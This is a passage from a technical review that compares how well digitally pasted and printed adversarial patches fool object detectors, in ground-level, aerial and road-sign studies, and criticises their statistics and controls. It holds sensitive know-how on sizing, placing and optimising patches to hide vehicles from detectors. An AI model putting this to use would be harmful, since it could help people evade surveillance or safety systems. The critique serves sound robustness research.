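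The paper gives separate rates for patches that fill less than 10% of the picture, 10% to 20%, and more than 20%. Only a third of the pasted patches made for Faster R-CNN were in the smallest group, compared with 97% of the printed ones. The effect of this imbalance can be estimated by calculating what the pasted rate would have been with the same mix of sizes as in the photographs. For the intended label on Faster R-CNN, the pasted rates were 7%, 64% and 83% in the three groups, and the photographs number 333, 9 and 2. The adjusted rate is

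$$\frac{333 \times 7\% + 9 \times 64\% + 2 \times 83\%}{344} \approx 9\%$$

The same calculation gives these rates for each kind of patch on its own detector:

| Detector | Intended label: pasted | Pasted, adjusted | Printed | Any label: pasted | Pasted, adjusted | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 9 | 17 | 89 | 80 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 6 | 70 | 55 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 8 | 3 | 78 | 62 | 29 |

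With the intended label, size accounts for most or all of the drop. On Faster R-CNN, the printed patches did better than the size-adjusted pasted ones. With any label, size accounts for only a fifth to a third of the drop. Size may also explain part of the large gap that remains, because the adjustment was incomplete and most of the printed patches were still smaller than any pasted patch in the same group.

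Success with any label also includes errors that have little to do with the adversarial pattern. Square patches were often labelled "kite" and circular ones "doughnut", apparently because of their shape. A plain colourful square might also have been labelled "kite", but the team did not photograph any unoptimised patches.

Some of the boxes may be correct detections of objects in the photograph. If a patch covers part of a person with the same area in the picture, and the overlap is a fifth of that area, the detector's box around the person has an IoU of about 0.11 with the patch, which is enough to count as a successful attack. COCO photographs contain many objects, so random pasting could often produce such overlaps. Running the detectors on the same pictures without patches would show how many of the boxes were already there.

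Patches made for SSD caused Faster R-CNN to output the intended label 14% of the time when printed, compared with 8% when pasted. Printed patches did better in all three size groups, so the mix of sizes does not explain the difference. This result also contradicts the paper's description of the pasted results as an upper limit on performance.

A few patches could explain this reversal. Each patch appears in 15 pasted pictures, but the number of photographs per printed patch ranges from 10 to 42. If one SSD patch had 42 photographs and succeeded in all of them, that patch alone would produce a printed success rate of almost 13%. The team also noticed that some patches contained areas resembling their target, such as an apple. The detector may simply be recognizing the apple in such a patch, and may still recognize it under conditions that destroy finer patterns.

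Faster R-CNN gave patches optimised against it the intended label in 21% of the photographs taken from nearly straight ahead, 16% of those from a moderate angle and none of the nine from a steep angle. It still put a box on the patch in seven of those nine, but with a different label, often kite or umbrella. The optimisation had included rotation and changes of size but no slanted views.

### Evidence from newer detectors

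Zhu and colleagues report that their AdvAD attack, among the most recent, still works after printing. They optimised a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, with a weight for each detector that changed during optimisation, and blanked out random pieces of the patch so that no single area became essential.

In the test with patches digitally pasted onto COCO photographs, the AdvAD patch reduced detection precision much more than unoptimised patches did. Mean average precision on YOLOv5 was 23.6% with the AdvAD patch and 53.8% with a plain white one. On SSD, which the team had not used for optimisation, the figures were 32.1% and 52.1%. The white patch reduced precision more than grey or random-noise patches on all three detectors, so a comparison with noise alone would have made the AdvAD patch look more effective.

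The physical evaluation has two parts, one with re-photographed composites and one with printed patches in real scenes. The real scenes include vehicles outdoors from several viewpoints, people and vehicles together, and people indoors. The published pictures show detections with and without the patch.

Zhu and colleagues describe the printed success rates as consistently high but give no figures, and they do not state how many photographs they took or how they chose the ones shown. The photographs show that the printed patch can work in some scenes, but not how often it fails or how much of the pasted patch's effect it keeps. The paper also includes no printed white or grey patch for comparison. In this respect, the 2026 evidence is no stronger than the pictures and video that Thys and colleagues published in 2019.

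Most of the success rates for printed patches at ground level come from older detectors, namely Faster R-CNN, SSD, YOLOv2, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and FCOS, which date from 2015 to 2019. Shack and colleagues tested YOLOv5, from 2020, indoors, but with only a few household objects and a picture of a person. Biton and colleagues took further measurements for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN using stickers.

Many current detectors use transformers, and none of these studies tested a printed patch on one. Printing could weaken a patch more or less against transformers than against the older detectors, whose results vary too much to support a guess. The same posters that had little effect on Faster R-CNN worked well on FCOS, and the detectors ranked differently when the pattern was on a shirt.

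## Measured differences for detectors viewing from above

From a drone or a tall building, a car may be only a few dozen pixels long, so the image captures little detail from a printed sheet on its roof. Three experiments tested printed patches under these conditions, with very different results. In one, the patches never worked. In another, they greatly lowered the detector's scores, in one scene as much as the pasted versions did. In the third, the patch never succeeded, but there were too few photographs to show whether printing had weakened it.

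### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a desert property. They ran four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN on the 22 video sequences, which were filmed mostly from 400 feet (122 metres) up. They used one version trained only on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. They trained the others further on overhead images: xView (satellite images at 0.3 metres per pixel), COWC (aircraft images at 0.15 metres per pixel) and OATML (drone photographs of a single military vehicle).

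For each version, the team used Lee and Kolter's method to make two patches, 160 and 320 pixels wide, and pasted them into overhead test images. The table gives mean average precision, then average recall, which is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The table omits the COCO version because it scored 0.00 even without a patch.

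| Pasted into the image | xView | COWC | OATML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Random pattern, 160 pixels | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Optimised patch, 160 pixels | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Random pattern, 320 pixels | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Optimised patch, 320 pixels | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

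The larger patch greatly reduced precision for both the COWC and OATML versions, but its effect on recall differed sharply. The COWC version stopped finding vehicles, although a random pattern of the same size accounted for 0.18 of the 0.45 drop in precision. The OATML version lost precision because it drew many false boxes, but it still found the vehicle almost as often as before, so even the pasted patch would have done almost nothing to hide the vehicle.

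For the printed test, the team made patches up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square on matte paper, office paper and fabric. They fixed some to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. In the frames they show, the xView version drew no false boxes on the roof patch, and it still detected the Jeep in most of those frames, usually as some kind of truck. The team judged the frames by eye and gave no success rates.

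They then checked whether they had printed the patches incorrectly. When they photographed the patches close up with a phone, the detector drew many false boxes on them but none on a photograph of a white wall, so the printed pattern still worked. But the false boxes did not appear in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached. The failure therefore did not depend on the drone, and the team suspected differences in scale and lighting.

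They also pasted a patch into one of the desert images, where it worked, so the unfamiliar scenery is an unlikely cause. This does not show that printing was the cause, though, unless the pasted patch was as small in the picture as the printed one.

### A patch 48 metres wide

Hartnett and colleagues think size was the main problem. In an xView image, a patch 160 pixels wide covers

$$160 \times 0.3\ \text{m} = 48\ \text{m}$$

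on the ground, about ten times the length of a car. The print was 1.2 metres wide, or one fortieth of that. At the scale of the satellite images, a real patch of this size would have been 4 pixels across, with room for 16 colour values in place of 25,600. The pasted test had measured the effect of an object larger than most buildings.

The mismatch in the drone footage was smaller than forty to one because the drone recorded finer detail than the satellites. The drone's lens is not on record, but this estimate assumes the 84-degree view of the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated. From 122 metres, a picture 1,920 pixels wide would span about 220 metres of ground, and the print would be about 11 pixels wide. That is 7% of the 160 pixels at which the program had optimised the patch, with about 15 texels across each pixel. The drone would have had to descend to roughly 8 metres for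 the print to fill 160 pixels.

In a digital test on one image, the far smaller change of shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect completely. Resizing the image around the patch had the same result.

The usual remedy is to vary the patch's size during optimisation, as in Expectation over Transformation. Lee and Kolter's method allows this, but Hartnett and colleagues did it for only one of their eight patches, the smaller one for xView. They varied its size between half and double its original 160 pixels and saw no improvement. This is not surprising, since even at 80 pixels the patch was about seven times the estimated width of the print. They optimised the other seven patches without random changes in size, angle or brightness.

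The failure therefore provides little evidence of how much printing weakens a patch of the right size, but it does show how a pasted test can hide a basic error. The software placed a 160-pixel square into each image, and no one had to ask how large the physical patch would be until someone had to choose paper to print it on.

The paper concludes more broadly that such attacks do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems. Many of the same researchers made a similar argument in a report on military uses of AI, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. One of their reasons is that cheaper and simpler methods of hiding often work better, which does not depend on the drone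 test. The test is much weaker as evidence about printed patches, because a patch optimised at its true size might have done better.

### Printed sheets on full-size cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, avoided the size error by scaling each digital patch to roughly its real size in the scene. They trained the YOLOv3 detector on the COWC dataset to find cars, then optimised patches on their own photographs of two attack sites: a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park seen from a drone at 60 metres. The software also made small random changes to each patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast.

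The team made two patch designs. One was a single sheet for the car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The other was a set of three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so an attacker could park between them without touching the car. The team tested the strips only in the side street because the cars in the car park stood too close together.

The team used the average percentage drop in objectness for pasted patches and the ratio of average scores, with the patch to without, for printed ones. These measures can disagree when they combine cars with very different scores, but here each printed ratio covers only one car. If that car's score without a patch is the same value $s$ in every frame, and $\tilde{s}_f$ is its score in frame $f$ with the patch, then over $F$ frames

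$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f}\frac{s-\tilde{s}_f}{s} \;=\; 1-\frac{\frac{1}{F}\sum_f \tilde{s}_f}{s}$$

The left side is the measure for pasted patches, and the right side is one minus the printed ratio. The conversion is therefore exact for a car with a steady score and approximate for one whose score varies. The tests also differed in that the pasted test included only cars that already scored at least 0.5, in the same images with and without the patch, while the printed test followed chosen cars through separate videos.

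The table shows the percentage reduction in objectness. The figures for printed patches are simple averages over the conditions the team reported, with the range in brackets.

| Scene and patch | Pasted random pattern | Pasted patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29 | 71 | 73 (66 to 80) |
| Side street, around the car | 22 | 81 | 41 (25 to 57) |
| Car park, roof | 51 | 88 | 51 (25 to 79) |

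The roof patch showed no measurable loss of effect in the side street when it was printed rather than digitally pasted. The printed patch worked on both test cars, in sun and shade, though slightly less well when the cars were moving. The printed strips kept about half the effect of the digitally pasted ones, and the printed car-park patches kept 58%.

The roof result is large enough to matter in practice. One car in the side street had an objectness score of 0.914 without a patch. At the average printed ratio of 0.27, its score would fall to about 0.25, well below the usual threshold of 0.5. In the car park, the white car's ratio was 0.746, which would reduce a score of 0.9 only to 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still find the car in a typical frame.

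In the car park, printed patches lowered the score by 79% on a blue car in the shade, 49% on a grey one in the sun and 25% on a white one in the sun. Light may have contributed to these differences, but results from the side street give only limited support for this. There, the grey car's results in sun and shade were almost identical, and the white car's differed by nine percentage points. The blue car also had a visibly lower score without a patch.

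The number of video frames makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The team recorded 4,699 frames with patches in the side street and 1,084 in the car park. At 25 frames per second, that is about three minutes of video from the side street and 43 seconds from the car park. The side-street baseline without patches lasted only 21 seconds. All the roof results come from three cars.

### The missing printed control

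Du and colleagues pasted random patterns into their images but never printed one. This omission matters most in the car park, where the pasted random pattern lowered objectness by 51%, the same as the average for the printed optimised patches. If a printed random pattern had lowered objectness as much as the pasted one, optimising the pattern would have produced no further reduction there on average.

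Under the same assumption for the side street, the roof patch's net reduction would be 44 percentage points when printed and 42 when pasted. The strips' net reduction would be 19 points when printed and 59 when pasted. The roof result in the side street is therefore the study's best evidence that an adversarial pattern still worked after printing, but it depends on a guess about a control that nobody photographed.

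A random pattern may also be too weak a control. Seen from above, fine random colours blend into a dull grey, whereas a plain sheet can be any colour. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted strips that a strong smoothing penalty had turned almost into a single colour still lowered objectness by 47%, more than half the 81% achieved by the best strips in that series. Random strips lowered it by 21%. A fair printed control would include plain sheets in a few colours as well as noise.

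In the same series, fine detail contributed little from this height. Strips made without a smoothing penalty lowered objectness by only 33%, while those made with a moderate penalty lowered it by 81%, even though the penalty restricted the optimiser. This fits the problem of too many texels per pixel, since a pattern with larger areas of colour loses less when the image is small.

### One printed experiment in two papers

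The printed results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* come from an earlier study by Du and colleagues. The paper's text describes the printing and filming as part of its own evaluation, but the caption of its results table credits the earlier study. All eleven ratios match that study's, and the totals of 5,225 and 2,126 frames equal the sums of its counts with and without patches. *Evaluating Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detectors in Satellite Aerial Imegery*, a short conference paper in Korean by the same two researchers, Woo and Lee, explicitly describes the work as a reproduction that combines its own pasted results with printed results from the original study.

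The two papers therefore provide one printed experiment and two pasted ones. The pasted results agree closely. In the newer study, the strips lowered objectness by 85.5% and the roof patch by 72.6%, compared with 81.4% and 71.2% in the original. Nobody printed the newer patches, which came from a different optimisation, so the original study's own pasted figures are the right ones to compare with the printed ratios.

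The newer paper's main finding is that the strips worked best in the pasted tests, while the roof patch worked best in the printed tests. The paper's explanation is that the strips depend on the car's surroundings, and so on exact placement, while a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. The strips' size may also have mattered. If the street images had about the same resolution as the detector's training images, 0.15 metres per pixel, a strip 20 centimetres wide would be little more than one pixel across, and a small error in position or focus would blend it into the road. The roof sheet would cover about 8 by 6 pixels.

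The pasted half of this finding depends on the measure. The newer paper also reports mean average precision in the side street:

| Placement | Pattern | Reduction in objectness (%) | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | – | 56.2 |
| Roof | Random | 29.1 | 20.0 |
| Roof | Optimised | 72.6 | 6.0 |
| Around the car | Random | 20.7 | 27.3 |
| Around the car | Optimised | 85.5 | 7.5 |
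| Two sides only | Random | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| Two sides only | Optimised | 67.4 | 10.9 |

By average precision, the roof patch was slightly stronger than the strips even when pasted, so printing did not change their order. Random patterns also look much more harmful by average precision than by objectness. On the roof, a random pattern lowered average precision by 36 points, 72% of the optimised patch's 50-point reduction, but had only 40% of the optimised patch's effect on objectness. A control is therefore even more important when a printed roof patch is scored by average precision than when it is scored by objectness.

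The choice of measure also affects whether simulating weather appears to help. Both teams added simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of sunlight during optimisation and concluded that this did not help, because objectness fell by less. In the newer paper, however, patches made with simulated weather lowered average precision more than the others did in all six comparisons. Du and colleagues had found the opposite with their own patches. They printed only patches made without simulated weather, so these results do not show whether it helps outdoors.

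### No successes in 21 pairs

Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal that they had restricted to their printer's measured colours. They put scaled-down copies on the cargo beds of two die-cast vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, in three kinds of light. They ran RetinaNet, one of the two models they had used to optimise the pattern, on each pair and excluded three pairs taken from too close. RetinaNet found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 remaining pairs.

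Zero successes do not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the pairs are independent, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to a chosen small value $a$:

$$(1-p)^n = a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - a^{1/n}$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $n = 21$,

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

Any true rate above 13.3% would produce 21 failures in a row less than 5% of the time. If a paper gives a bound without a sample size, readers can solve the formula for $n$. A bound of 0.133 gives $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.867 \approx 21$. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the bound, here 14%.

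In simulation, the decal succeeded in 12.1% of views from nearly straight above. This is below the bound, so the printed test does not exclude it. If printing had changed nothing and the true rate were still 12.1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be

$$(1-0.121)^{21} \approx 0.067$$

or about 7%. The result hints at a loss but is not strong evidence of one. Shrestha and colleagues say this themselves and report only the bound.

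The evidence is weaker still because the 21 pairs came from only seven poses, and photographs of the same model from the same place under different lamps are not fully independent attempts. If each pose counts once, the bound rises to 35%, and the chance of seeing no successes at an unchanged rate of 12.1% rises to 41%. The true uncertainty lies between the two calculations.

The three excluded close-range pairs also affect the bound. RetinaNet found the vehicle without the decal in two of them, and in one of those two the decal hid the vehicle by lowering the score from 0.570 to 0.356. Including those two pairs would give one success in 23, with an upper bound of about 19%. Excluding close-range pairs is defensible, but a patch should work best from close up, so the rule removed the conditions most favourable to the attack.

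In six of the seven poses, the printed decal changed the average score by about 0.01 or less, and in the seventh it lowered the score by 0.15. These scores are more informative than the count of successes because they suggest that the decal had almost no effect from most positions, rather than an effect just too small to cross the threshold.

Part of the reason may be that the miniatures were easy to detect. Without the decal, RetinaNet gave the vehicle a score of at least 0.95 in 20 of the 24 photographs. The simulated successes that the team shows started from scores between 0.57 and 0.90, and the one printed success started from 0.57. If the decal can hide only vehicles that already have lower scores, it had few chances to succeed in this test. Comparing the printed and simulated decals at similar starting scores would show whether the printed one did worse.

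The team also photographed the miniatures only from almost directly above, indoors and on a driveway, so the results do not cover slanted views or haze.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the three printed experiments on the points most likely to explain their results.

| | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch width during optimisation | 48 m for the smaller xView patch | Close to its real width | 2.0 m |
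| Width of the print | Up to 1.2 m | 1.2 m on the roof | 2.0 m at model scale |
| Images used for optimisation | Other places | The same street or car park | A simulated city |
| Pasted or simulated effect on the detector | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Printed effect | None seen | Objectness 25% to 80% lower | No successes in 21 pairs |
| Printed control | None | None | None |

Size distinguishes the desert test from the other two, but it cannot explain why the decals on miniatures had so little effect, since the program had optimised them for the right size. The decals were already weak in simulation. Over all viewing angles, the decal made RetinaNet miss 5.1% of vehicles, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary cargo marking. Testing such a weak patch in print can show little about how much printing weakens patches, because the patch has hardly any effect to lose.

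Du and colleagues also had an easier task, because they optimised each patch on hundreds of photographs of the place where they would use it, taken from the same height. This suits an attacker who wants to hide a car in a particular car park from a camera in a known position. Hartnett and colleagues wanted a patch that would work somewhere new, and Shrestha and colleagues wanted one that would work on different vehicles and from a range of heights. Du and colleagues' success is weak evidence that patches would work under these harder conditions.

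Measuring the drop in objectness can detect effects that counting missed vehicles would not. This difference between the teams' measures matters less than it may seem, because the side-street roof patches also lowered the average score below the usual threshold.

Height may also have contributed. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the attack success rate against SegFormer-B0, a model that labels pixels, fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres. The printed roof patches of Du and colleagues also worked less well from 60 metres than from 40, though the cars, scene and patches also differed between the two heights.

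Shrestha and colleagues write that two independent studies point in the same direction as their own result, which makes a real loss from printing more plausible. One is the desert test, where the size error is enough to explain the result. The other is *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, whose printed data come from Du and colleagues. Shrestha and colleagues also cite Du and colleagues as having shown that the attack does transfer, so the same videos serve as evidence on both sides.

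No published test of detectors viewing from above has changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed. The desert experiment would be a good place to start. Researchers could optimise a new patch at the 10 or so pixels that a 1.2-metre print occupies in the drone footage, paste it into the existing frames at that size, and print it only if the pasted version worked.

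## When a pasted result can stand in for a printed one

Researchers can cheaply decide which patches to print by first pasting them into images at the size of the real print. Hartnett and colleagues would have found their problem with scale this way before they hired a drone. In many papers, researchers go further and substitute the pasted result for a printed one.

Pasting a patch digitally takes little more than computer time, and anyone with the same files can repeat the test exactly. Researchers can compare attacks on the same photographs, with every patch at the same size and position and in the same weather. Samples can also be far larger. *REAP* covers 14,651 road signs, whereas Jan, Messou and colleagues, in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, took a little over 3,000 photographs of printed pictures, even with a remote-controlled turntable. The *REAP* team argues that most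 printed trials are too small to support statistical conclusions, and Yuan and Zhang point out that repeating them in traffic can be unsafe.

If the attacker can edit images, pasting reproduces the attack. For example, someone who uploads altered pictures to an automatic filter doesn't need to print anything, and the tester only has to copy the filter's resizing and compression. Pasting is also enough for questions about optimisation alone, such as which of two methods lowers a detector's scores faster.

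A pasted result can support a claim about a printed sticker only with a further argument. The usual arguments are that realistic pasting makes pasted and printed results match, that pasted tests rank attacks correctly even if their success rates are too high, and that a printed patch cannot do better than its pasted version.

### Fitting patches to real road signs

*REAP* takes its signs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs from around the world that comes with an outline of each sign. To paste a patch realistically, the software follows five steps:

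1. Fit an ellipse to the sign's outline, or a polygon if the ellipse fits poorly.
2. Compare this shape with the sign type that a separate classifier predicts, and refer any mismatch to a person.
3. Use four points on the outline to calculate the perspective transformation from a sign seen head-on to the sign in the photograph.
4. Scale the patch in inches, using a standard size for each type of sign.
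5. Estimate the light from the sign's own pixels and adjust the patch to match.

The fourth step is approximate, because a stop sign can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide and the photograph does not show which. The fifth uses a simple formula:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

$P$ is the patch and $P'$ is the adjusted version. $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and $\alpha$ is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5 on a shaded sign, $\alpha$ is 0.4, and white in the patch file becomes 0.5 while black becomes 0.1.

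For comparison, the team ran a simpler kind of test, common in earlier work. They pasted one clean, computer-drawn sign of each type at a random place on a photograph and rotated it by up to 15 degrees. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, meaning that the detector missed the sign or mislabelled it. The last three detectors had undergone **adversarial training**, in which a model learns from pictures containing patches made to fool it.

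| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patch, drawn signs | Large patch, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9 | 5.1 | 98.8 | 53.6 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4 | 12.7 | 98.9 | 64.3 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6 | 0.1 | 52.7 | 4.3 |

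The small patch was 10 inches square, and the large one was two rectangles of 10 by 20 inches. The team compared the rates from the two tests for each type of sign and found no clear relationship between them. They conclude that success in simple digital tests does not predict success in realistic conditions, and that patches may be a smaller threat than earlier work suggested.

The two tests also used different patches. The team optimised one set on drawn signs and the other on 50 real photographs per sign type. A weaker second set is unlikely to explain the drop, because small patches made on drawn signs also did poorly when the team moved them to real ones. Their success rate fell from 43.9% to 2.7% against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, and from 73.4% to 12.2% against YOLOF. The change of test therefore accounts for most of the drop, at least on these detectors.

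These results show that more realistic pasting gives much lower rates, but they don't show that the lower rates match those of printed patches. The team photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, giving 44 pairs of photographs. They then digitally pasted the patch into each photograph of the bare sign and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch. The perspective transformation placed the corners about a third more accurately than shifting and scaling alone, and the best adjustment for light left a typical error of 0.11 in the pixel values. These photographs would have allowed a matched comparison of attack success, but the team used them only to check how closely the pasted patches resembled the printed ones.

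A close resemblance between pasted and printed patches is weak evidence that their attacks are equally strong, because a detector can react to differences that barely affect the average pixel error. The estimate of light also assumes that a sticker reflects light as the sign does, but many road signs have a coating, absent from ordinary paper stickers, that reflects headlight beams back towards the driver.

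### Learning what a printer and camera do

Researchers can train a neural network on pairs of digital files and photographs of their prints instead of writing formulas for colour and light. Jan and colleagues did this with 200 pictures, an inkjet printer and a phone. Their network takes a digital picture and imitates how it would look printed and photographed. They then optimised an attack on this imitation, using Expectation over Transformation (EOT) to prepare the attack for different viewpoints.

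The attack spread faint noise over the whole picture, so its success rates do not apply to patches. The team printed 102 altered pictures and photographed them from straight ahead. The classifier gave 91% of them the attacker's label, compared with 78% for an attack that used EOT without the network.

Of the two kinds of network the team trained, the one whose output looked more like real photographs led to a weaker attack, with a success rate of 85% compared with 91% for the other. Starting from actual photographs of the prints gave 84%. The team suggests that the less faithful network removed more of the original picture's features, which made the classifier easier to fool.

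Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, put similar networks inside the optimisation, so that the attack had to work on simulated prints at each step. In one experiment, they tried to hide number plates from a detector by changing only the plate's pixels. They printed each whole picture and photographed it with a phone, so the test used re-photographed composites.

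As digital files, 19 of the 20 pictures fooled the detector, with or without the network. After printing, 11 of the 19 still worked without the network and 14 with it. But the version with the network could change each pixel three times as much and ran for 60 optimisation steps instead of 40. Either difference could explain the three extra successes.

Both teams report attack success rates for the files and the real prints, but not for the simulated prints. Their results therefore do not show whether the networks can replace printing in an evaluation. Testing that would require running the classifier or detector on the simulated prints and comparing the success rate with the rate for real ones. The networks were also trained on flat prints seen from the front, so they cannot predict what happens on a car or a shirt.

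### Viewing one patch from many positions

Yuan and Zhang's AdvScene starts with photographs of a real scene taken from many sides. Software turns them into a three-dimensional reconstruction made of soft, coloured blobs, which it can draw from new viewpoints. An existing attack method then optimises a patch for one view. AdvScene reproduces the patch by adding blobs to the object's surface, constraining them to stay on the surface and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The patch then stays fixed and only the virtual camera moves.

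AdvScene is the best-validated method in this section because the team compared its success rates with those of real printed patches. They photographed each of seven objects about 305 times and rendered the reconstruction from the same camera positions. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "overlay" is the usual kind of pasted patch, warped to match the viewpoint.

| Distance | Angle from straight ahead | Printed | Overlay | Patch in reconstruction |
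|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency with the printed patches. This figure is 100 minus the difference between the two overall success rates, so it would be just as high if the two versions succeeded in completely different views. A more useful comparison is the average error across the eight groups, which was 6.3 percentage points for the reconstruction and 19.0 for the overlay. The overlay was closer to the printed result in three groups, including the two beyond three metres.

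Some of the variation may arise because the groups contain different mixes of objects. At angles over 45 degrees, the success rate of printed patches rises from 0.2% within a metre to 66.9% just beyond it, and distance alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

The team then used AdvScene on 87 other scenes, with 2,457 drawn views of each. Patches optimised without EOT almost never worked away from their original view. Simulated changes in geometry helped most, while blur, noise and compression alone did very little. Similarly, in *REAP*, adding random changes in either noise or colour during optimisation barely affected how often the patches hid a sign.

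These larger tests include object detectors, but AdvScene was validated against the printed photographs on only one classifier. The tests also cannot answer questions about printing. Yuan and Zhang found that a penalty on unprintable colours made little difference, but their reconstruction copies the patch's colours from the file, including any that a printer would replace. Their finding shows that the penalty does not weaken the attack, but not whether it helps in print.

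### Whether pasting ranks attacks correctly

A researcher who only wants to know which of two patches is better may not need accurate success rates. Suppose patch A succeeds in 85% of pasted tests and patch B in 70%. If printing lowers both rates by the same proportion, A stays ahead. B overtakes A if the share of its success rate that it keeps is more than 1.21 times (85/70) the share A keeps. For example, if A keeps 50% of its rate and B keeps 65%, A would succeed in 42.5% of printed tests and B in 45.5%.

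The ranking from pasted tests is therefore most reliable for patches that lose similar shares of their effect when printed. Most of the adversarial T-shirts lost similar shares, and their ranking on each detector stayed the same. The three attacks that Kurakin and colleagues printed lost very different shares, and their ranking reversed.

Wu and colleagues write that digital performance "correlates well" with results from printed posters, but they give no correlation coefficient, and their choice of posters made a correlation likely. They printed four patches because these did well when pasted, and compared them with controls such as a white sheet and the Seurat painting. When pasted, the four patches had lowered YOLOv2's average precision to between 10.7% and 18.9%, while the painting had lowered it only to 43.4%. Even a crude test would detect a difference that large. The comparison gives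 less evidence about whether pasting can rank the four patches against each other.

Pasted tests cannot rank attacks when every attack succeeds. In the digital tests by Jan and colleagues, all the attacks produced the intended label on every picture. After printing, the basic iterative attack succeeded on none of them, an attack called RP2 on 55%, and the other methods on 78% to 91%. The classifier's confidence on the digital images did not predict this difference either. A version of the basic attack with stronger noise produced an average digital confidence of 1.00 in the false label, but only 1% of its prints worked.

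When two attacks have similar digital scores, the one that scores higher can work worse in print. Purnekar and colleagues also attacked a network that identifies which printer produced a document. Their basic attack fooled it on 100% of image sections as files and 27% after printing, while the version with EOT scored 96% and 75%. The EOT version could also change pixels more, so the two attacks differed in more than method.

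Patch placements can also rank differently when pasted than when printed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* found that strips around the car worked best when pasted and a roof patch best when printed, although the pasted ranking depends on the measure used.

Tests on drawn signs and real signs can also rank detectors differently. On drawn signs, the small patch fooled the adversarially trained YOLOF 73.4% of the time and the ordinary DINO 56.9% of the time. On real signs, it fooled YOLOF 12.7% of the time and DINO 28.0% of the time. Someone choosing between them from the drawn-sign results would have picked DINO, which was easier to fool on real signs.

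A ranking of patches from pasted tests is most believable when the patches have the same size and placement, similar amounts of fine detail, and success rates that are clearly different and well below 100%. If the success rates are all near 100%, the tester can use smaller patches or add blur to separate them. The order may depend on which change the tester makes, so it helps to try several.

### Whether the pasted rate is an upper bound

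Pasted patches usually fool vision systems more effectively than printed ones because the pattern was optimised under pasted conditions. Printing and photographing the patch then alter the pattern in ways that were not optimised, and most such changes weaken the attack.

The success rate of pasted patches is a strict upper bound on that of printed ones in one case, when the attacker can design a new patch for every photograph. Software can then give the pixels the same values that any printed patch would produce, so the attacker can do at least as well by pasting as by printing. This assumes that the printed patch doesn't change anything outside its own area, for example by casting a shadow.

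This bound applies to the best possible pasted attack on each photograph. The pasted success rate in a paper usually comes from a single patch that was used on every photograph, and the optimiser that found it did not try all the alternatives. The printed version of that patch may therefore do as well or better.

Published results include several exceptions. Xu and colleagues optimised their altered pictures through a real printer and camera, and the prints fooled the classifier more often than the files did. The patches that Biton and colleagues optimised while projecting them onto objects could behave the same way, because the colours in the file matter only after the projector and camera have changed them. A pasted test of a patch made this way leaves out the changes it was optimised for, so the test doesn't measure the patch's physical effect.

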